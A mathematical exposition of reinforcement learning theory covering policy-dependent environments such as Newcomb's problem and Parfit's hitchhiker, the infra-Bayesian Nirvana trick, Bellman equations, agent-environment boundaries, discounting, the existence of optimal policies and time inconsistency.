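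These results concern methods that assign values to actions. Bell and colleagues suggest learning the value of whole policies instead. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that evaluates a list of candidate policies. Aryal and colleagues tested it on a Newcomb problem with boxes of 1 and 10 and a predictor that reads the policy with accuracy $\alpha$. Switching from two-boxing to one-boxing raises the chance that the larger box is full by $2\alpha - 1$ but gives up the certain 1, so one-boxing is better if $10(2\alpha - 1) > 1$, or $\alpha > 0.55$. (With the original sums, the threshold is 0.5005.) The agent chose correctly on both sides of the threshold. But it was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the experiment tested how it chooses, not whether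 it can learn that the environment depends on its policy.

In practice, small changes in policy may produce only small changes in the environment. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) study learners whose deployed policy changes the rewards and transitions. They prove that repeatedly retraining on the environment the last policy produced converges to a performatively stable policy, if the objective is regularized and the dynamics meet certain conditions. Further retraining would leave such a policy unchanged.

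A stable policy is not necessarily the best one. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes it from the performatively optimal policy, which has the highest value when each policy is evaluated in the environment it produces, and criticizes earlier work for pursuing only stability. In Newcomb's problem, the two can differ greatly in value. If a player starts by always one-boxing, the box is always full, and retraining on that environment recommends two-boxing. The box is then always empty, but retraining still recommends two-boxing, so the process has reached a stable policy worth 1,000.

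### Why data from one policy cannot reveal the dependence

An agent can't tell from its own experience that policy-independence fails, because for any single policy there is an ordinary environment that produces exactly the same history distribution.

To construct it, let $P$ be the history distribution that a fixed policy $\pi$ produces in some policy-dependent environment. Wherever the denominator is positive, define

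$$\bar\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \frac{P(h_{1:t})}{P(h_{<t}a_t)}$$

and choose any percept distribution for the histories and actions that never occur. The result is a fixed table of percept probabilities, which stays the same if the agent changes its policy. As long as the agent really draws its actions from $\pi$, we have $P(h_{<t}a_t) = P(h_{<t})\,\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$, and therefore

$$P(h_{1:t}) = P(h_{<t})\;\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})\;\bar\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

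We get the product formula by repeating this step for $P(h_{<t})$ and each earlier history. So $P$ is the history distribution of $\pi$ in the policy-independent environment $\bar\nu$.

A player one-boxes with probability $p = 0.9$, and the predictor fills the large box with the same probability $p$. This player would face the same outcome probabilities in an ordinary environment where the large box is full with probability 0.9 for every policy. In both environments, the player takes only the large box when it is full with probability 0.81, only the large box when it is empty with probability 0.09, both boxes when the large one is full with probability 0.09, and both boxes when the large one is empty with probability 0.01. The environments differ only for other policies. For a player who always two-boxes, the ordinary environment gives an expected payoff of 901,000, but the real payoff would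 be 1,000 because the predictor would leave the large box empty.

Learning doesn't avoid this, because in the history-based framework a learning algorithm is itself a single policy. If a learner's probability of one-boxing falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over many rounds, its data match an environment in which the chance of a full box depends on the history and falls at the same rate. The data could rule out a constant chance of a full box, but assuming a constant chance is stronger than assuming policy-independence. A particular agent's hypotheses may still not include $\bar\nu$. For example, AIXI's may not if the percepts depend on its own incomputable choices.

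Someone applying a theorem can correctly predict what will happen under the current policy, or that policy's value, even if policy-independence fails. But to claim that the policy is optimal, or that another would earn more, they need to know how the environment would respond to policies the agent isn't following. The evidence has to come from knowledge of how the environment works or from running several policies. In the first round, for instance, players who one-box with probability 0.9 find the box full nine times as often as players who one-box with probability 0.1.

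### The Nirvana trick

One repair turns a policy-dependent environment into a set of ordinary ones. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy developed it as part of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents that can't describe their world exactly. In this theory, a hypothesis can be a set of environments without probabilities attached to its members. The agent judges each policy by its worst expected result in the set and picks the policy whose worst result is best. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* gives a formal account of the trick, which works as follows:

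1. For every deterministic policy $\sigma$, make a copy of the environment that responds as if the agent were following $\sigma$, whatever the agent actually does.
2. Add a special percept called Nirvana, which ends the history and counts as infinite reward. In the copy for $\sigma$, it occurs as soon as the agent takes an action that $\sigma$ would not have taken.
3. Put all the copies into one set, without probabilities.
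4. Score each policy by its worst expected reward across the set, and choose the policy with the highest score.

Each copy is policy-independent because its $\sigma$ never changes. For Newcomb's problem with an opaque box and a 99% accurate predictor, there are two copies:

| Agent's policy | Copy that assumes one-boxing | Copy that assumes two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 990,000 | Infinite | 990,000 |
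| Two-box | Infinite | 11,000 | 11,000 |

The worst case is always the copy that assumes the agent's true policy, because any other copy offers infinite reward. The agent therefore compares 990,000 with 11,000 and one-boxes.

This approach requires the worst-case rule, because an agent that instead gave each copy some probability and took an average would get an infinite value for both policies and have no basis for choosing. The infinite reward also violates the bounds on rewards that most theorems about AIXI-like agents assume. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* considers replacing it with a reward of 1 at every later step. That is mathematically cleaner, but it may not rule out the wrong copies when the predictor's forecast concerns an unlikely situation or one far in the future.

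The trick also requires some chance that a wrong prediction will be exposed. Suppose both boxes are transparent and a perfect predictor fills the large one only if the policy would take one box on seeing it full. The player's policy is to take only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. In the copy that assumes the player always takes both, the large box is always empty, so the player takes both and the assumption about a full box is never tested. Nirvana never occurs, and the policy's worst case is 1,000, no better than always two-boxing. If the predictor errs even rarely, the box is occasionally full, the player contradicts the assumed policy by taking only that box, and the trick works again. For perfect predictors, the post proposes either deliberate random exploration or a modified kind of measure that counts some events of probability zero as barely possible.

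*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* does not cover every way an environment can depend on the policy. Its proof that an optimal policy exists requires that changes in the policy at very late times have little effect on the present. In a repeated Newcomb problem, for example, the predictor may fill the box on the condition that the player will one-box for the next 100 rounds, but not on the condition that the player will one-box forever.

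The number of copies also grows very quickly if we list them one by one. On the two-lever machine, a policy for three steps must specify a lever after each of 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 possible histories, so there are 2²¹ = 2,097,152 deterministic policies.

An agent can lose reward by choosing for the worst case where it could have used probabilities. Aryal and colleagues measured this with two levers that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the better lever can also lose the agent 1,000. When 99% of worlds were safe, their worst-case agent had a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. When 99% of worlds were risky but the Bayesian agent's prior put the risk at only 1%, median regret was 9.6 for the worst-case agent and 609.6 for the Bayesian agent.

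## Computing values and optimal policies with the Bellman equation

To compare policies, we need a number for each of them. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of future rewards when an agent follows it in a given environment from a given history onward. Leike writes it as

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \;\Big|\; h_{<t}\Big]$$

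The discount weight $\gamma_k$ sets how much a reward at step $k$ counts, and $\Gamma_t$ is the total weight of step $t$ and all later steps. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ turns the sum into a weighted average, so values lie between 0 and 1 if rewards do. The optimal value $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the highest value any policy can achieve after the history $h_{<t}$.

Definitions of value vary between papers. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, for instance, defines it as the expected sum of rewards up to a fixed last step. The numerical examples below do the same, because totals are easier to check by hand than weighted averages.

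### The recursion for a fixed policy

The expectation runs over whole futures, but we can calculate it one step at a time. The Bellman equation averages first over the next action and then over the next percept:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \sum_{a_t}\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}a_t)$$

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}a_t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)\big(\gamma_t r_t + \Gamma_{t+1}V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{1:t})\big)$$

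With finitely many steps, we compute values backward from the last one. With infinitely many, there is no last step, so Leike stops the calculation at some step $m$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error is at most $\Gamma_m/\Gamma_t$, the share of the discount weight from step $t$ onward that falls on step $m$ and later.

The recursion also gives values after histories that the policy never produces. The conditional expectation in the definition is undefined for these histories because it would require dividing by a probability of zero. The recursion uses only $\pi$ and $\nu$, which both specify probabilities after every history.

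### Deriving the optimal value

The Bellman equation for the optimal value lets us find the best policy without calculating the value of every policy. Its derivation is easier to follow if we weight all rewards equally and fix the last step, so let $V$ be the expected total reward still to come.

1. At the last step, the value of a policy is an average of the expected rewards of its possible actions. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the best the agent can do is always take an action with the highest expected reward.
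2. One step earlier, each action $a$ and percept $e$ lead to a separate subtree, which contains all the histories that begin with $hae$. Taking $a$ and then following $\pi$ is worth $\sum_e \nu(e \mid ha)\,[r + V^\pi(hae)]$.
3. **This is the step that uses policy-independence.** To maximize that sum over policies, maximize inside each subtree separately:

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{e}\nu(e \mid ha)\,\big[r + V^{\pi}(hae)\big] = \sum_{e}\nu(e \mid ha)\,\big[r + \max_{\pi}V^{\pi}(hae)\big]$$

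4. The value of the current step is again an average over actions, so the agent should put all its probability on the best one. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the calculation reaches the present.

In the third step, the left-hand side uses one policy for all the subtrees, while the right-hand side allows a different policy in each, so the right-hand side can't be smaller. To show that the two sides are equal, we take the best policy for each subtree and combine these policies into one.

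Stitching requires an agent that can tell the subtrees apart, which complete memory makes possible. It also requires that the percept probability $\nu(e \mid ha)$ of entering a subtree not depend on what the policy would do inside it, and that the percept probabilities inside not depend on what the policy does elsewhere. If either dependence exists, the value of the stitched policy may differ from the sum of the values we calculated for its parts.

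The result is the Bellman equation for the optimal value:

$$V^*(h) = \max_{a}\sum_{e}\nu(e \mid ha)\,\big[r + V^*(hae)\big]$$

Writing out the recursion from step $t$ to the last step $m$ gives a formula in which maxima and sums alternate:

$$V^*(h_{<t}) = \max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{m}r_k\Big)\prod_{i=t}^{m}\nu(e_i \mid h_{<i}a_i)$$

The order of the maxima and sums matters because each maximum comes after the sums over earlier percepts, which lets each action depend on what the agent has seen by then. If we moved all the maxima to the front, the agent would have to fix its entire sequence of actions in advance, so listening for the tiger would waste a step.

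(Leike prints this formula with each reward multiplied only by the probabilities of percepts up to that reward, although the sums also run over later percepts. Taken literally, this counts early rewards too often. Two presses of L on the original machine would be worth 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.1, which is more than two presses can ever pay.)

Ng and colleagues derive AIXI's rule for choosing actions by replacing the known environment in the same alternating formula with a weighted mixture of environments. AIXI's planning therefore also relies on the third step, and uncertainty about the environment doesn't remove the assumption.

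### When a worse lever is worth pressing

Suppose the first press of R permanently raises L's chance of paying from 0.7 to 0.95, while R still pays with probability 0.4. The payout probabilities now depend on the history, but only on whether the player has ever pressed R.

After that first press, L is always best, so $n$ remaining presses are worth $0.95n$. Before it, the player compares pressing L now with pressing R now, and in both cases plays optimally afterward:

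| Presses left | L now, R not yet pressed | R now, R not yet pressed | Best value once R has been pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.70 + 0.70 = 1.40 | 0.40 + 0.95 = 1.35 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 0.70 + 1.40 = 2.10 | 0.40 + 1.90 = 2.30 | 2.85 |

L is the better first move with two presses left, and R is better with three. Pressing R first lowers the immediate expected reward by 0.30 but adds 0.25 to the expected reward of every later press of L, so it increases the total only if at least two such presses follow.

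This machine changes its behavior only in response to the player's past presses, so policy-independence holds and the Bellman equation still applies.

### Why a deterministic policy is enough

Some deterministic policy is optimal whenever an optimal policy exists, which depends on conditions on rewards, discounting and the sets of actions and percepts. When several actions are possible, the policy can take one with the highest value, and mixing in a worse action would only lower the average. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* uses this fact to drop probabilistic policies from its analysis. If two actions tie for the highest value, the agent can take either or randomize between them without changing its value.

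Leike calls a policy optimal only if it attains the optimal value after every history, including those it never reaches. This is stricter than having the highest value at the start, but only for histories the policy cannot reach. A policy with the highest value at the start must also act optimally after every history it can reach, because otherwise improving it there would raise its starting value.

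The same isn't true of policies that are only nearly optimal. A policy that gets no reward after an event with probability 0.01 may lose only 1% of its value at the start, but once the event has occurred, it may be as bad as possible. A theorem that guarantees near-optimality at the start therefore doesn't guarantee it later.

### A hitchhiker who can't afford to be rational in town

Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows what happens when the third step fails. In the version quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, someone is dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops. The driver, who is completely selfish and extremely good at reading faces, offers a lift in return for \$100 from a cash machine in town. The hitchhiker is just as selfish and says yes, but once in town he would have no reason to pay. In the fuller text on LessWrong,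 the driver sees that the hitchhiker is lying and drives off.

Suppose the rescue is worth 10,000, the payment costs 100, and the driver reads the hitchhiker's policy without error. The first action is to ask for the lift, the first percept is either the town or the empty desert, and the second action, in town, is to pay or refuse. Backward induction starts in town, where refusing is worth 0 and paying is worth −100, so the hitchhiker refuses. The driver foresees this and leaves the hitchhiker in the desert, where the hitchhiker earns 0. A hitchhiker whose policy is to pay earns 10,000 − 100 = 9,900.

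The comparison in town is correct because anyone already there is 100 better off refusing. The error is to apply it in the desert as though both policies had the same chance of reaching town. That chance is 1 for a policy that would pay and 0 for one that would refuse. If a modeler uses any fixed chance of rescue for both policies, the calculation favors refusal, because refusing then saves 100 whenever the rescue happens.

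If the driver judges the policy correctly with probability $\alpha$, paying is worth $9{,}900\alpha$ and refusing is worth $10{,}000(1-\alpha)$. Paying is better once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.5025, so backward induction selects the worse policy even if the driver is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

The paying policy has the highest value at the start, but it takes the worse action after a history it is certain to reach. This can't happen in an ordinary environment. Bell and colleagues point out that in their policy-dependent processes, unlike in ordinary MDPs, the best policy also depends on where the interaction begins. For example, someone who starts in town, with no driver to convince, should keep the 100.

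Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* compares the problem to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In both, the agent sees the good outcome before it has to make the costly choice. An agent that chooses a complete policy in advance, including what to do on seeing the city, pays the \$1,000 and survives.

### A predictor that punishes the likelier action

Policy-dependence can make the Bellman equation fail even when there is only one step and therefore no subtree to optimize. In another constructed example, a predictor knows the probability $p$ that the player presses L. It names the more likely lever, or L if the two are equally likely, and gives a reward of 1 only if the player then presses the other lever.

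A player who always presses the same lever is always predicted and earns 0. A player who presses one lever with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$ earns 1 whenever they press the less likely one, so the value of the policy is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. The maximum value is 1/2, at $p = 1/2$. The closest published example is Death in Damascus, though Death there picks a city at random instead of always choosing the more likely one.

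Replacing the average over actions with its largest term is the step that fails here. At $p = 1/2$ the predictor names L, so pressing L is worth 0 and pressing R is worth 1. By the Bellman equation, the player should always press R. But doing so changes the prediction to R, and pressing R is then worth 0.

The same is true at every other value of $p$, since the player should always press the rewarded lever more often. No policy is therefore strongly ratifiable. Bell and colleagues note that this can happen when the environment changes abruptly with the policy, as it does here when $p$ passes 1/2. As a result, the learners covered by their convergence theorem can't converge to any policy.

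### What can still be computed

Every policy still has a value in a policy-dependent environment. Once we fix $\pi$, we can compute its value with the recursion for a fixed policy, using the percept probabilities that $\pi$ produces. For the hitchhiker who pays, this gives −100 for the remaining step in town and 9,900 at the start.

We can then compare whole policies by their starting values and look for the best. Bell and colleagues show that a best policy exists for any starting distribution if transitions and rewards change continuously with the policy. A best policy can also exist without continuity, as the even mixture does against the predictor above. But if that predictor also gave no reward whenever both levers were equally likely, no policy would be best, because the player could get as close to 1/2 as desired but never reach it.

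We can no longer use backward induction, which needs only 21 comparisons between levers on the two-lever machine with three steps. A search over whole policies has to consider more than two million deterministic ones and may still miss the best policy if that policy is random.

Changing the interface can sometimes restore the shortcut. If the hitchhiker could sign a binding contract in the desert, the signature would be an action in the history, and the driver could respond to it without reading the policy. Backward induction would then give signing a value of 9,900 and not signing a value of 0.

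### Values depend on where the agent ends

So far, the boundary between agent and environment has been fixed. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that the optimal value function can depend on where this boundary is drawn. For example, a program that plays Atari games usually shrinks the screen image before a neural network processes it. We can count the shrinking as part of the environment or the agent. The program runs identically either way, but the optimal value function is generally different.

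Jiang's smallest example has two contexts, A and B, that occur equally often. The only action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't distinguish the contexts, and its only candidate value function assigns 0.5 to both. This function is wrong by 0.5 in each context if we treat A and B as separate, but correct if we merge them into one context with a random reward. The data and the learner's behavior are the same under both descriptions.

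A standard performance guarantee nevertheless differs between the two descriptions. With unlimited data, the guaranteed reward is 0.5 in the merged description but only −0.5 in the other, even though the learner has only one action and so can't choose badly. The guarantee subtracts a penalty when the class of candidate functions doesn't contain the true value function, and whether the class contains it depends on the boundary.

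According to Jiang, optimal policies and optimal values also depend on the boundary. Only the expected reward of a fixed policy from the starting distribution is independent of it, because anyone can estimate that reward by running the policy and averaging the results. Suppose the original two-lever machine determines in advance, by independent random draws, whether each lever would pay on the next press. Always pressing L earns an average of 0.7 per press wherever we draw the boundary. The best policy for a player who sees only past payouts also earns 0.7. If the observed state includes the draws, the best policy presses whichever lever is about to pay and earns 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82.

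In the extreme case, which Jiang calls "boundary 0", the starting state contains every random number that the episode will use, so all later transitions are deterministic. Any reinforcement learning problem can be described this way, but the resulting optimal value is that of an agent that knows the outcome of every chance event beforehand.

This can happen by accident when a tree search copies a simulator's entire memory. The copy includes the random number generator, so the search plans with knowledge of draws the real agent can't foresee. Replaying the past actions and observations instead corresponds to a different boundary, the one that fits an agent whose policy depends only on its history.

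Demonstrations from such a planner may be useless. In another of Jiang's examples, an episode ends with a reward of 1 with probability $p$ of at least 1/2, and the learner must act to make $p$ high. Jiang replaces this random reward with two final states, which require different actions to get the reward. An expert who can tell the states apart always gets 1, so it has no reason to raise $p$ and may act arbitrarily until the final state. A learner who can't tell them apart needs to raise $p$, so it learns nothing useful from watching the expert.

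Keeping the complete history doesn't determine where the boundary between agent and environment lies, because a history of downsampled screens lacks detail that a history of full screens contains. Each optimal value is correct for policies that can use the information on the agent's side of the boundary, so the optimal values can differ without contradiction. But a claim that an agent is within some distance of optimal is incomplete unless it specifies which percepts the competing policies receive.

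It may also be impossible to check from data whether a class of functions contains the true value function. Jiang proves this with a case where each reward is either a fair coin toss or determined by the context. The data can distinguish the two only if some context occurs twice, and a repeat becomes arbitrarily unlikely as the number of possible contexts grows. History-based problems always have this difficulty, because no history occurs twice in a single run.

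Jiang instead proposes stating assumptions as averages over the data that the learner's possible policies would generate, and comparing the learner with a policy its functions can express. In the example with two contexts, this guarantees 0.5 under either description. Jiang doesn't recommend giving up the older analyses, whose stronger assumptions make the mathematics easier.

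## Choosing a discount and horizon so that an optimal policy exists

A fully specified environment can have no optimal policy. Suppose a button gives a reward only the first time the agent presses it, and the reward is $1 - 1/(n+1)$ if this happens at step $n$. Pressing at step 1 gives 1/2, and pressing at step 2 gives 2/3. If rewards are summed without discounting, pressing one step later always gives a larger total, but never pressing gives 0. Every policy's total is less than 1. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) uses a nearly identical environment, with the comment that "immortal agents are lazy", and *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) uses one with these rewards.

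If the agent has a last step $m$, it again has an optimal policy, which is to press at step $m$. But increasing $m$ delays the press, and in the limit the agent never presses. The usual remedy is to discount future rewards.

### How far ahead a discount reaches

A discount function, which supplies the weights $\gamma_t \ge 0$ in the definition of value, is summable if the weights have a finite total. The remaining weight $\Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k$ is then finite at every step. Geometric discounting, the most common kind, uses $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for a fixed factor $\gamma$ below 1. With a factor of 0.9, the button has a best policy. (The values below omit the division by $\Gamma_1$, which is the same for every policy.)

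| First press at step | Reward | Weight | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.810 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.547 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.656 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.590 | 0.492 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent should press at step 3. In general, waiting from step $n$ to step $n+1$ increases the discounted reward exactly when $n(n+2) < \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The right-hand side is 9 for a factor of 0.9. For 0.99 it is 99, so steps 9 and 10 tie for best, and for 0.999 the best step is 31. As the factor approaches 1, the best step grows without bound, and in the limit the agent again never presses. Hutter warns that the policy obtained in this limit can perform very poorly, so someone has to fix a factor below 1 in advance.

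The effective horizon measures how far ahead a discount reaches. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, it is the smallest number of steps after which at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight is left:

$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon\}$$

For geometric discounting, the ratio is $\gamma^k$ whatever the agent's age. With a factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 1%, we need $0.99^k \le 0.01$, which gives 459 steps. For the power discount $1/t^2$, the remaining weight is about $1/t$ except at very small $t$. The ratio is then about $t/(t+k)$, and the horizon is about $99t$. Hutter also uses the weights $1/(t(t+1))$, for which the remaining weight is exactly $1/t$ and the horizon exactly $99t$. At a tolerance of 1%, the horizons compare as follows:

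| Discount | Age 1 | Age 100 | Age 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime of 1,000 steps, equal weights | 990 | 892 | 1 |
| Geometric, factor 0.99 | 459 | 459 | 459 |
| Power, $1/(t(t+1))$ | 99 | 9,900 | 99,000 |

A quoted horizon means little without its tolerance. Hutter sets the tolerance at one half, which reduces the 459 steps to 69 and the $99t$ to $t$. (Anyone who copies horizons from Leike's table of discount functions should check the entry for the "subgeometric" weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, where the term in $\sqrt t$ lacks a factor of 2. At age 100 and a tolerance of 1%, the horizon is about 113 steps, and the printed formula gives about 67.)

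To use a finite lifetime, the modeler must know its length beforehand. Geometric discounting is easy to handle mathematically, and Lattimore and Hutter note that it describes an agent with a probability of $1-\gamma$ of dying at each step. But its horizon never grows, and Hutter points out that for every fixed horizon some task needs a longer one. For example, five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. He recommends the power discount $1/t^2$ because it requires no choice of time scale and makes the agent more farsighted as it ages. However, the agent starts out impatient. At age 1, it would rather have a reward of 0.6 now than 1 at the next step, since the next step has only a quarter of the weight.

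The effective horizon only limits how much the steps beyond it can matter, so an agent with a long horizon need not wait. With the weights $1/(t(t+1))$, a first press at step $n$ is worth $1/(n+1)^2$, so the agent presses immediately although its horizon at that point is 99 steps.

### The existence theorem

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists in every environment if the rewards are bounded, the sets of actions and observations are finite, and the discount is summable. They define policies as deterministic, so the optimal policy is deterministic too. They also assume that the history and action determine the reward. Leike instead allows random rewards but requires a finite set of percepts. Either assumption is enough for the proof because it allows only finitely many histories of a given length.

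1. Measure the distance between two policies by the first step at which they would act differently after some history. The later this step, the closer the policies.
2. Show that the space of policies is compact, meaning that every infinite sequence of policies contains a subsequence that converges to a policy. There are only finitely many ways to act at step 1, so infinitely many policies in the sequence agree there. Infinitely many of these also agree at step 2, and so on. The choices on which they agree define the limit policy.
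3. Show that value is continuous, meaning that policies that are close together have similar values. Two policies that agree before step $t$ produce the same histories up to that point. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their values at the start can differ by at most $\Gamma_t/\Gamma_1$, which goes to zero because the discount is summable.
4. A continuous function on a compact space attains its maximum, so some policy has the highest value.

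With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, two policies that agree for the first 44 steps differ in value by at most 1% of the scale, even if they act differently at every later step.

The maximum in the last step is the highest value at the start. To get a policy that is optimal after every history, we apply the same argument after each history and combine the resulting choices, as in the derivation of the Bellman equation.

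Each condition excludes a simple counterexample. If the agent could name any whole number $n$ and receive $n/(n+1)$ at once, it would have infinitely many actions and no best one. If the button gave a reward of $2^n$ when first pressed at step $n$, a discount factor of 0.9 would make that press worth $1.8^n$, which grows without limit. Bounded rewards needn't lie between 0 and 1. Leike notes that we can rescale them to this range without changing which policies are optimal, as long as the environment's probabilities sum to one.

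A summable discount is sufficient for an optimal policy to exist, but not necessary. Lattimore and Hutter require only that the expected discounted reward after step $t$ go to zero as $t$ grows, uniformly over all policies. Every summable discount meets this condition in every environment. The condition can also hold without discounting, if the environment's rewards fade quickly enough. Lattimore and Hutter find this option elegant because the rewards can then encode any preference about timing, but an explicit discount gives the designer direct control over how shortsighted the agent is.

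The word "uniformly" is essential. An earlier version of the paper, *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), required only that the remaining reward go to zero for each policy separately. The undiscounted button satisfies that weaker condition, because a policy earns nothing more after pressing, and nothing at all if it never presses. But no policy is optimal there, so the existence theorem as stated in 2011 is false. The 2014 condition excludes the button because, at any step $t$, some policies still have almost the full reward of 1 ahead of them. The 2014 version of the theorem is therefore the one to use without a summable discount.

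### A button that pays for the plan

The proof also depends on policy-independence, because step 3 requires that two policies that have acted identically so far have received the same percepts with the same probabilities. Without policy-independence, an optimal policy may not exist, as a constructed variation of the button shows. Before the first step, the environment takes the agent's policy as input and computes the step $n$ at which the policy would first press if all earlier rewards were 0. It then gives a reward of $n/(n+1)$ at step 1 and nothing afterward. A policy that would never press gets nothing.

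With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that would first press at step 10 has a value of 0.9 × 10/11, or about 0.818. For step 100, the value is about 0.891, and no policy reaches 0.9. There is again no best policy, because the reward always arrives at step 1, so discounting doesn't penalize a later press. Randomizing doesn't help if the reward is the average of $n/(n+1)$ over the steps at which the policy might first press, since every term in that average is below 1.

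Rewards are still bounded, the agent has only two actions, and the discount is summable. We can also keep the set of percepts finite by giving a reward of 1 with probability $n/(n+1)$ instead of a reward of $n/(n+1)$. But the value is not continuous in the policy. "First press at step 100" and "never press" agree for 99 steps. Their discounted rewards differ by less than 0.00003 for the original button, but by 0.891 here. As $n$ grows, the policies "first press at step $n$" converge to never pressing and their values rise toward 0.9, but the value of never pressing is 0.

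The existence results for policy-dependent environments described earlier don't cover this case, because they rely on continuity conditions that it violates. For the same argument to work with a utility defined on whole infinite histories, that utility must also satisfy such a condition. Near-optimal policies do exist, and planning to press at step 99 secures 99% of the unattainable limit. But no optimal policy exists, so a theorem that starts with "let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy" doesn't apply here.

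### Plans that the agent does not carry out

An agent may have an optimal policy at every step and still never carry one out. Suppose the agent at the original button gives full weight to rewards at the current and next steps and none to later rewards. At step 1, pressing would give a reward of 1/2 now or 2/3 at step 2, so the agent plans to press at step 2. At step 2, the choice is between 2/3 now and 3/4 at step 3, so it postpones again. It waits forever and receives no reward, even though the existence theorem applies to each decision separately.

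This is time inconsistency, in which the agent changes its plan without learning anything new. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer \$50 in three years and three weeks to \$20 in three years, but prefer \$20 now to \$50 in three weeks. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by $1 + \kappa \times \text{delay}$, produces this reversal. With $\kappa = 1$ per week, \$50 in three weeks is worth 50/4 = 12.50, less than \$20 now. Three years (156 weeks) ahead, the \$20 is worth 20/157, about 0.13, and the \$50 is worth 50/160, about 0.31. Geometric discounting can't reverse the preference, because three weeks of delay always multiply the value by the same factor.

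To describe discounting in general, Lattimore and Hutter let the agent use a different list of weights at each age. Write $d^k_t$ for the weight that an agent at step $k$ gives to a reward at step $t$. They prove that the agent is time consistent in all environments if and only if, for every $k$, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ with

$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad\text{for all } t \ge k$$

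The agent's relative weights for any two future steps must never change. If they do, its preferences can reverse as it ages. This happens in an environment where the agent chooses between a reward of $r$ at the earlier step and a reward of 1 at the later step, with $r$ between the old and new ratios of the later step's weight to the earlier step's.

Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if weights depend only on the delay, geometric discounting is the only consistent choice. Such weights satisfy $d^2_{t+1} = d^1_t$, and the consistency condition above requires $d^2_{t+1} = \alpha_2 d^1_{t+1}$, so each weight must be the previous one divided by the constant $\alpha_2$. The power discount is also consistent, because its weights depend on the step number rather than the delay. An agent using it at age 1 is impatient about steps 1 and 2, but it already agrees with the patient choices it will make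 between steps 1,000 and 1,001. Resetting the step counter mid-run would destroy this agreement.

Raising a geometric discount factor during a run also causes inconsistency. An agent at the button with a factor of 0.9 plans to press at step 3. If its factor has risen to 0.99 by then, it will wait until step 9 or 10.

Small inconsistencies do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the value lost, as judged by the agent at step 1, by the sum of the changes in the weights from each step to the next. Rounding errors therefore can't cause a large loss. Cutting off a summable discount after $N$ steps can't either if $N$ is large enough, because the loss is at most roughly the total weight of steps $N$ to $2N$. Even a short search can be harmless when the weights inside its window decline. In the button example, an agent that looks only two steps ahead but applies a factor of 0.9 to the second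 step still presses at step 3, because 0.75 now is more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from waiting. Game programs often search to a fixed depth without any discount. Lattimore and Hutter say that serious inconsistency seems rare in them, presumably because few games reward endless delay as the button does.

### A game between successive selves

An agent that knows its weights will change can take this into account. Lattimore and Hutter model such an agent as a game with one player per step. Each player chooses only the action at its own step, but it judges the entire sequence of rewards by its own weights. The solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, a policy in which no player, after any history, could do better by changing only its own action.

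In one example, the first player weights rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2, and the second player weights rewards at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. At step 1, the first player can either take a reward of 4 and end the game, or take a reward of 1 and let the game continue. The second player then chooses either a reward of 3 at step 2, or a reward of 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3.

| Rewards | Worth to the first player | Worth to the second player |
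|---|---|---|
| 4 at once | 8 | – |
| 1, then 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, then 1, then 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent passes up the 4 because it expects to earn the 9 in the last row. At step 2 it changes its plan, and the result is worth only 5 by its original weights. An agent that foresees this change takes the 4, which is worth 8 by the same weights.

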